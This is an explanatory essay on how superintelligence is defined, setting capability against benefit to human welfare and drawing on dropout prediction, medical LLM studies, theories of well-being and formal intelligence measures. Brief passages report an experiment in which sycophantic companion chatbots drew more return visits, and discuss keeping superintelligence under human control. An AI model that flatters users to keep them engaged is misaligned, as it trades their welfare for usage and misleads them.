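# Defining superintelligence: capability compared with benefit to human welfare

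## Capability, benefit and welfare

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This definition concerns capability, meaning what a system can do under stated test conditions, regardless of how people later use it. Critics object that performance leaves out what a system costs, how it works outside the test and whether it improves people's lives. Some of them would judge AI by its effect on human welfare instead. A capability criterion defines or ranks systems by their performance, and a benefit criterion defines or ranks them by how much better or worse they make people's lives. The same system can be rated differently under the two criteria, as the following example of simple school software shows.

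In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction began running the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's probability of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's records. The system predicted graduation well. Nearly 97% of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. The overall rate in the state is close to 90%.

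Whether the ratings helped the students is a separate question. A warning is supposed to bring help to someone who would otherwise drop out, so its benefit is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the system and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the label, so Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between risk categories. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is a fair estimate of the label's effect, at least for students near it. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the labels may have helped many students or none.

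We therefore cannot infer the system's effect from its accuracy, or its accuracy from its effect. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a cruder rule, which ignored individual students and sent help to schools and districts with poor prospects, would have raised graduation at least as much, although it predicts slightly less well. They caution against assuming the same of places unlike Wisconsin. Moreover, if every warning had led to fully effective help, the high-risk students would have graduated like everyone else and the warnings would have looked mistaken.

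The cruder rule also shows that a counterfactual effect depends on the alternative used for comparison. The system may have produced a 5% gain over giving no warnings, but apparently no gain over simply helping the weakest schools.

### Three questions about superintelligence

Disputes about superintelligence often confuse three questions: what the word should mean, how valuable a given system is, and what developers should aim to build. Someone could answer all three in terms of capability, but defining the word by capability does not commit anyone to judging value or choosing aims the same way. Pharmacologists call a drug potent when a small dose has a large effect, but they do not infer that it is good for a particular patient or that manufacturers should make drugs as potent as they can. "Intelligent" is a word of praise in a way that "potent" is not, which is perhaps why people so easily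 move from one question to the next when they discuss superintelligence. Still, Rafizadeh (2026) can ask the question in his title, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, only because the word leaves the answer open.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) are about as critical of capability criteria as anyone. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, they argue that flourishing, a multidimensional account of welfare that covers health, relationships, meaning and living conditions, should be a primary test of AI's success and a governing objective for its development. They also write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, will be "a meaningless achievement" unless it serves flourishing. But that warning presupposes that someone could achieve AGI without any gain in flourishing. They object to treating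 capability as success, which still allows AGI to be defined by capability.

A developer can combine the answers in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, discussed superintelligence in terms of how smart AI becomes relative to people, but made human control and empowerment the test of what to build. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered this control. It also argued that even perfectly aligned AI (roughly, AI that reliably pursues what people intend) might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, a system could greatly benefit its users and still be the wrong thing to aim for. The position is coherent, although a company's stated aims are poor evidence of what it will do.

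### From capability to welfare

If a capable system improves someone's life, it does so through a chain of steps. Someone deploys it, people use it, the use changes some outcome, and the outcome makes a life go better. Something can break at each link:

- From capability to deployment: an able system may never reach the people it could help, or may reach them in a setting unlike the test.
- From deployment to use: people who have the system may distrust it, find it irrelevant or simply stop opening it.
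- From use to outcome: users may leave out what the system needs to know, misread its answers or follow the wrong ones.
- From outcome to welfare: the result that improves may matter little to how the person's life goes, or may come at the expense of something that matters more.

More than two-thirds of Wisconsin's school districts regularly used the state's system, so the problem probably arose after adoption. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that there was no systematic record of what the schools did.

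In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either one of three large language models or whatever help they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used the models included one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

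Some of the models' ability was therefore lost because people described their symptoms incompletely, and some because people did not pick the right suggestion from those they received. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information needed. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The finding that neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures is more durable.

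Greater capability can bring benefit when users are trained. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a model's help. But they resisted the model's wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation that seemed to support it, compared with 92% when it had no citation. Benefit also depends on people continuing to use the system. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) notes that a digital health tool can fail entirely if people abandon it, however accurate it is.

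Whether better outcomes improve welfare is a separate question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had an AI tool made fewer errors of several kinds, including wrong diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because so few patients in either group reported feeling no better that a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

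### Three theories of welfare

Whether that last step succeeds depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains it as what is good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. A donation to charity, for example, may be admirable without doing the donor any good. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the now-standard division of theories to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted them into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The three agree about many things, such as untreated illness, which is usually painful, unwanted and bad on any objective list.

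They disagree about whether the woman in this example is better or worse off. She spends her evenings with a companion chatbot, a program built for friendly or romantic conversation. She enjoys it and does not feel lonely, but over a year she stops seeing her friends.

Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If the evenings are more pleasant than what they replaced, and she does not suffer from her isolation, a hedonist must count them as a gain. There is some evidence that they are pleasant. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better in the moment after conversations with a chatbot than after writing a journal. Whether the effect lasts is an open question, and it matters to a hedonist because the balance covers a whole life, including any later grief. Ruan and colleagues cite a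 woman whose chatbot lost its memory of her about once a week, and who wept with friends each time as if over a breakup.

Under hedonism, the mere fact that nobody is there does not count against the chatbot. Many philosophers think this is a problem for hedonism. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were plugged in. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against dismissing hedonism on this example alone, because hedonists can ask where the intuition comes from and whether we should trust it.

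Desire theories hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so how well someone is doing depends on which wants count. The woman wants to talk to the chatbot tonight, and she does. But if she also wants close friends, and wants about one's life as a whole take priority, she is doing badly without them, however pleasant her evenings are. And if she wants a friend, not just the feeling of having one, mistakenly believing that she has one does not satisfy that want.

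Parfit imagines a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and real suffering if you go without. A theory that merely adds up satisfied desires implies that you have reason to start taking it. A company that earns more the longer people chat has a motive to build something similar. Some desire theorists respond that the best life is the one a person would want if she were fully informed, which here would include knowing how a year of evenings spent chatting affects a friendship.

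Objective list theories name goods, often including friendship and knowledge, that benefit a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. If friendship is on the list, the woman has lost something even if she sincerely reports that she has never been happier. As Ruan and colleagues describe, a chatbot that replaces friends has no fears or memories of its own to share in return, and it gives nothing up for her. (The economist Amartya Sen's approach would focus instead on her substantive freedoms, meaning what she is really able to do and be.) The usual complaint against lists is that they are élitist. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that they seem to allow something to add to your well-being while leaving you "utterly cold". A hybrid theory avoids this by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. But if the woman has stopped wanting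 friends, a hybrid theory makes it harder to say what she has lost.

Researchers face this disagreement when they choose what to measure. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 active users of conversational AI by how close their relationship with it was. Users with closer relationships reported much more satisfaction of their need to feel connected, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. Researchers who measured only connection would therefore reach a different conclusion from those who measured only loneliness. Neither association establishes cause. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people who use chatbots for companionship have lower well-being, but this does not establish cause either, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek out such companions.

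### External costs, proxies and Goodhart's law

The woman's bargain with the chatbot company may suit them both, but her friends have lost her companionship. Their loss is an external cost, meaning one that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller and is missing from the price. Similarly, when a homeowner pays a gardener to clear leaves with a petrol blower, a neighbour who works nights loses her morning's sleep without compensation. A benefit criterion has to count such losses, which neither the company's revenue nor the woman's own satisfaction includes.

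The accuracy score for Wisconsin's dropout-prediction software had a similar gap. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former student who objected to listing children as "high risk": "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Her reaction doesn't measure harm, but it does identify a drawback that nobody could see in the graduation figures.

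Welfare is hard to measure, so people often measure a proxy, something easier to count that stands in for what they care about. A parent who hopes that a child is coming to love books might count the pages she reads. This works fairly well until the parent starts paying her by the page. Then she picks books with large print and skims them, and the page count rises without her loving books any more than before. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the generalisation that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

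The page count depends partly on how much the child enjoys reading and partly on other things, such as print size and skimming. While nobody is trying to raise the count, those other things stay roughly constant, and a higher count mostly reflects more enjoyment. Once the count earns a reward, the child raises it in the easiest way, which may not involve enjoying reading more. How badly a proxy fails depends on how hard people try to raise it and how many easy ways there are to do so, so the law is better read as a strong tendency than as a theorem.

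Some proxies mislead even when no one is optimizing for them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where a model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Anyone who used agreement with guidelines as a proxy for safety would have missed these recommendations, although follow-up found no patient who was harmed by them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether its proxy resembles the real outcome.

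How often users return to a companion chatbot can be a misleading measure of its benefit to them, even though people do tend to return to things that are good for them. Ruan and colleagues describe a three-week experiment in which Ibrahim and co-workers assigned people to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree. People with the more sycophantic versions were more likely to return for future conversations but ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions. A company that selected for return visits would therefore choose the more sycophantic version.

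Measures of capability come under the same pressure. OpenAI proposes to set shared safety thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It may be a good guide to capability today, but if crossing a threshold brought burdensome obligations, a developer would have a reason to build systems more capable than their perplexity suggests, perhaps by developing tools or adding later training that doesn't improve text prediction. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect the capability that perplexity misses.

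## Definitions that compare machines with humans

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except designing machines would not start the explosion.

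In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke this argument into steps and defined a grade of machine for each. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which gives some idea of how far "far surpass" might be. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that only starts to think faster has not become more intelligent.

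In an early essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, and he listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields it would cover. His better-known definition, which he called tentative, comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and is quoted by Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*. It describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". This later version omits both the comparison with the best human brains and the list of fields.

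The book describes three forms that such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

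Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026. They place AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays Go. They offer these definitions informally, viewing intelligence as a continuum and the exact boundaries as not very important.

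### Four choices

Anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with humans has to choose which humans the machine must beat, in which domains, by how much, and with what time and money. The main definitions differ on all four, and some do not specify all of them.

| | Which humans | Which domains | What margin | What limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | None |
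| Chalmers | The most intelligent human | One overall measure of intelligence | The gap between that human and a mouse | None, but speed alone does not count |
| Bostrom | "Humans", without further detail | Virtually all "of interest" | "Greatly exceeds" | None, but great speed can be enough |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts | Virtually all domains of human interest and activity | Reliably better | Ten years and 2010 technology for the experts, a tenth of the time or less for the machine |

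If a system only had to outperform each person separately to count as superintelligent, a large and varied organisation might already qualify. Companies regularly design airliners, for example, which no single person could do. Genewein and colleagues chose expert collectives as their point of comparison, partly to avoid having to separate individuals from groups, since a single ASI may itself consist of millions of instances. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its most capable member or through a team of the ideal size.

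Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ enormously at any given task, and a machine may be far above them in one ability and well below them in another. He defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and places superintelligence beyond that. He points out that no human meets the standard for full AGI, because the best surgeon and the best contract lawyer are different people. Others would call such a system superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches experts in every area, without exceeding them, between their two terms, though they grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

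The human baseline also moves, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Chalmers fixes it at current humans and counts people with brain implants as artificial. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case in which people may use whatever they can invent. Those people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imaginary experts to ten years and the technology of 2010, which is too little to build an ASI.

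Bostrom does not specify who has to find the domains "of interest". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that intelligence, like health or well-being, carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable, and that disputes over terms such as "superintelligence" partly reflect different aims for society. This seems right. A software company's list of domains would probably include many kinds of programming and perhaps nothing about calming a frightened child. But choosing which abilities to count is different from judging that using them does good. Persuasion and code-breaking, for example, belong on most lists partly because of the harm they can do. Bostrom's definition is therefore still a capability criterion, although not a neutral one.

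Restricting the list to human interests also leaves out tasks that no human would think of. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, repeats an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun is sure that if someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Some learning algorithms would be unaffected by the same change because they never relied on the original order. A machine could outperform humans at many such tasks and still not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

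A large margin can only be measured on a scale, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. The comparison with a mouse helps intuition but doesn't provide a number, because a mouse cannot do most of what the cleverest human does. Some domains also leave no room for a large margin. In noughts and crosses, two careful adults always draw, and a superintelligence would also draw against them, so it could be better only by being quicker or cheaper.

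Definitions most often omit how much time and money a system may use. Suppose a system outperforms every chemist, but each answer takes a billion dollars' worth of computing. The definitions given by Good, Chalmers and Bostrom set no cost limit that would exclude it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The system would be no more capable, but far more people could use it. Genewein and colleagues' own definition limits time but not money. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead describes intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, so a system that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing for each answer may not be very intelligent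 by his description.

### Hard cases

A chess engine plays better than any human but can do nothing else, so it fails all of these definitions. Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller apply this term to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and to AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. The qualifier is necessary because a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic better than humans, would otherwise count as superintelligent.

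It is less clear whether a chess engine combined with a thousand other specialized systems would count as superintelligent. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that a single agent combining the abilities machines already had would outperform any person on average across all possible problems. He may be right, but in an average, skill at translating hundreds of languages can make up for an inability to plan a week's work. A definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains does not let strength in one domain offset weakness in another.

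Suppose a system outperforms every expert in 95 of 100 domains but falls below the average person in the other five. Good's definition excludes it because it does not surpass humans in every intellectual activity. Aguirre would probably not accept it even as full AGI. For Chalmers, it depends on how much the five weaknesses lower an overall measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of real systems to be uneven in this way and would easily count it as AGI, but to be an ASI it would also have to outperform experts working together. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" could be read to include or exclude it.

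Counting the domains in which a machine surpasses humans will not settle whether it is superintelligent, since anyone can turn 95 into 99 by dividing mathematics into more branches. It matters more which five are missing. If they are skills like judging wine and writing limericks, few people would refuse to call the system superintelligent. If they include learning from experience and planning over several months, the system could not run a project by itself, and someone would have to supply what it lacked to use its other abilities. It might still be dangerous, since, as Yampolskiy notes, an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous if it is superior to humans in a few strategic domains. A government worried about new weapons, for example, would care little about the machine's weaknesses in unrelated domains.

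A million human-level copies working together would not necessarily be a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires the collective to outstrip every existing cognitive system, including companies and whole scientific fields. How much the copies gain from working together depends largely on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The copies would be much better suited to checking a million invoices. Copies of a single mind also bring less variety than a million different people, though they can share what they learn far more directly. According to Genewein and colleagues, sufficiently similar AI instances can pool the raw signals from which they learn.

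Commenters on the guide disagreed about how much extra minds add. One measured scientific output using four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen about as much, and he attributed the fall to the inability of science to absorb its own results. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easiest discoveries. These figures are informal, and neither explanation applies neatly to machines that share memories. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that a million minds achieve close to a million times as much as one. If each copy is only as able as the median human, a million copies might not outperform tens of thousands of experts at mathematics, even if they could do far more routine work, such as checking invoices.

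The definitions differ most sharply on a system equal to a human but 100 times faster. Bostrom's speed form includes it, while Chalmers would exclude it because speed is its only advantage. The definition of Genewein and colleagues compares one year of the system's work with ten years of work by 10,000 experts. The experts put in 100,000 years of work, while the system puts in the equivalent of 100, or 1,000 if it had the full decade. It therefore falls far short, even if it is as good as an expert and loses no time to coordination.

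More time might not be enough for human-level minds to match a superintelligence. *Satori Before Singularity* imagines human-level AIs living at enormously accelerated speed in a virtual world, with no competition for basic resources. It concludes, with qualifications, that such a society could meet a limit that only a greater-than-human mind could pass. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach suggests how the society might get past that limit. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence are directly good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so they have the same indirect reach. If fast minds can design a better kind of mind, their own limits need not stop them for long. But a definition that counts indirect reach and sets no time limit would then include almost anything that could eventually invent a superintelligence, perhaps even humans.

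### Yampolskiy's objection

Yampolskiy thinks that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that humans are not general in this sense, because machines can already learn things that humans cannot, such as how to predict someone's age and sex from a photograph of the retina. By his definition, an AGI could learn anything learnable, so nothing could exceed it in scope. He adds that an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. He concludes that the definitions alone settle the debate about how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, in favour of a sudden jump.

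Yampolskiy's disagreement with Genewein and colleagues is partly about what "AGI" means. He accepts that an AGI restricted to human domains would merely be human-level AI, which is what they mean by AGI. Even in his vocabulary, there is still a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

The more serious problem is that Yampolskiy treats what an agent can learn as if it were what the agent can already do. A bright child may be able to learn plumbing, but she can't yet install a boiler. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and two agents that can learn all the same things may differ enormously in how fast they learn them and how well they perform afterwards. Yampolskiy himself treats learning time as a limit when he suggests showing that a task is beyond humans by estimating whether an average person would need more than 120 years, a generous lifespan, to learn it. By the same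 reasoning, an AGI that needs 10,000 years to master medicine is not yet superintelligent at medicine.

His point about Bostrom's three forms has the same weakness. If an AGI could achieve them, it could become a superintelligence, but this is a claim about its indirect reach. How long the change would take depends on facts about research and hardware, not on how superintelligence is defined.

He is right, though, that human ability is an odd threshold. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913, because most people can't either. Nobody is likely to build that machine. Any real AGI will be as good at arithmetic as a calculator from the start, and Genewein and colleagues also expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence will therefore probably be blurry in practice, but there will still be clear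 cases on either side.

### What the definitions leave open

All of these definitions leave open how the machine works. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But he expected later ones to be designed by other machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If his definition had required neural circuitry, a machine that reached the same performance in another way would not have counted.

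Bostrom also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He accepts that this might matter greatly for some moral questions, but he focuses on the causes and consequences of superintelligence. Chalmers sets consciousness aside too. He stipulates for his argument that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. People who disagree about machine minds can therefore use the same definition, but we cannot tell from it whether a superintelligent system's own existence could go well or badly.

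The definitions also omit goals. Bostrom needs this omission because he claims that almost any level of intelligence could accompany almost any final goal, and that claim would be false by definition if intelligence included good aims.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require it to be useful or docile, although he believed that human survival depended on building one early. He also wrote that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, while the quotation in Chalmers stops just before it. If Good had made docility a requirement, a disobedient machine would not have counted as ultraintelligent however intelligent it was, and he would have needed another word for the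 danger he had in mind.

Genewein and colleagues separate usefulness from capability for a related reason. They considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They worried, among other things, that readers would take this to mean that humans would be obsolete. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to get something they found worthwhile from the system.

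Chalmers comes closest to asking about welfare directly. He writes that we care about an intelligence explosion because we care about particular capacities, including the capacities to do science and to be happy. Whether each capacity would grow with intelligence is a separate question, and he finds such growth more plausible for science than for happiness.

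## How performance beyond humans is measured

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a well-known scale of intelligence that does not mention humans. They compared psychologists' definitions, concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments, and turned this idea into an equation. Both later worked on the report by Genewein and colleagues, which places a theoretically perfect agent at the upper end of its continuum of intelligence.

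### Universal intelligence

The equation gives every agent a single number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action in the light of what has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. After each action it returns something for the agent to observe and a number called the reward.
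- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. A one-bit description gives a weight of 1/2, and each further bit halves it.
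- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. The sigma in front means that we add up the agent's weighted results in all of them.

The environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

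Deep Blue, the chess computer, has very little universal intelligence. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue does poorly in other environments. A crude program that records how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment compatible with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

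A simple example shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions one, two and three bits long. Agent A performs perfectly in the simplest environment and poorly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the others.

| | Simplest (weight 1/2) | Middle (weight 1/4) | Most complex (weight 1/8) | Total | Total with weights reversed |
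|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 | 0.725 |

A is narrowly ahead, but B wins easily if we reverse the weights, even though neither agent has changed. This matters because the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in a few characters, while another would need pages of rules. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, in effect a programming language, before assigning complexities. Changing the machine can alter a complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But in the toy case, changes of at most two bits are enough to reverse the ranking.

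Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine is simple. This is plausible, since a third agent that scored 1, 0.9 and 0.9 would beat both A and B under any weights. The closer a system comes to being better at everything, the less its rank depends on the task weights, so the problem is probably worse for comparing today's uneven systems than for recognising an extreme superintelligence.

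*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple hypotheses may be wise when several fit the evidence, but it does not follow that success in simple environments should count for more. For example, someone assessing a system that will help run a hospital has little reason to base most of its score on noughts and crosses.

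The reward in the equation is whatever the environment supplies. One environment might reward an agent for curing simulated patients, and another with an equally short description might reward it for poisoning them. An agent that excels at both gets equal credit for each. Suffering that the agent observes has no effect on the score if it doesn't affect the reward. Universal intelligence therefore measures only capability, and a high score is not evidence that anyone would be better off.

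Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of presuming value-neutrality, by which they mean presenting a goal as purely technical when it rests on social or ethical assumptions. Legg and Hutter claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, but this is hard to reconcile with the need to choose a reference machine. Giving equal credit for producing a cure and producing a poison is also a choice, reasonable for measuring power but poor for deciding which systems to build.

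Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their measure. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The measure does reward fast learning, since an agent that works out an environment in fewer attempts usually has more chances to collect rewards.

The measure is a definition rather than a test, because nobody can compute $K$ or try an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by comparing intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passed a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal and accept that tests for it are imperfect.

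Legg and Hutter suggest that testers could approximate an agent's universal intelligence score by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. The equation also doesn't show where humans fall on the scale, which anyone using it to identify superintelligence would need to know. Our brains are specialised for the information our senses provide, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might already outscore us.

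### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg also co-wrote, compares AI systems with people instead. It ranks systems by performance, from level 0 for software without AI up to level 5, and separates narrow systems from general ones. The examples below show where the paper placed systems in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
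|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (a system here would be an artificial superintelligence) |

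For levels 2 to 4, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level depends on how well it performs on most tasks, and it may do better on some. The grid sets no minimum margin, so a general system could reach level 5 by doing slightly better than the best human at each task, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance. Abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals, would also count as superhuman.

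Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should "focus on potential, not deployment". A system that has demonstrated it can do the required tasks qualifies, even if nobody uses it. Their main reason is that deployment depends on law, social acceptance, ethics and safety as well as on the machine. If we defined AGI by how many workers it had replaced, the same system could be AGI in a country that allowed it but not in one that banned it. Judging potential also allows researchers to test a system for dangerous abilities in isolation, without first releasing it.

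This is a good argument for keeping use out of a definition of capability, but it does not show that use is unimportant, and Morris and colleagues do not claim that it does. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that brought out its best work. They therefore wanted tests to approximate how a system performs in deployment, rather than under ideal conditions, on tasks that people value. A tester who follows this advice has to decide which users, instructions and interface count as normal.

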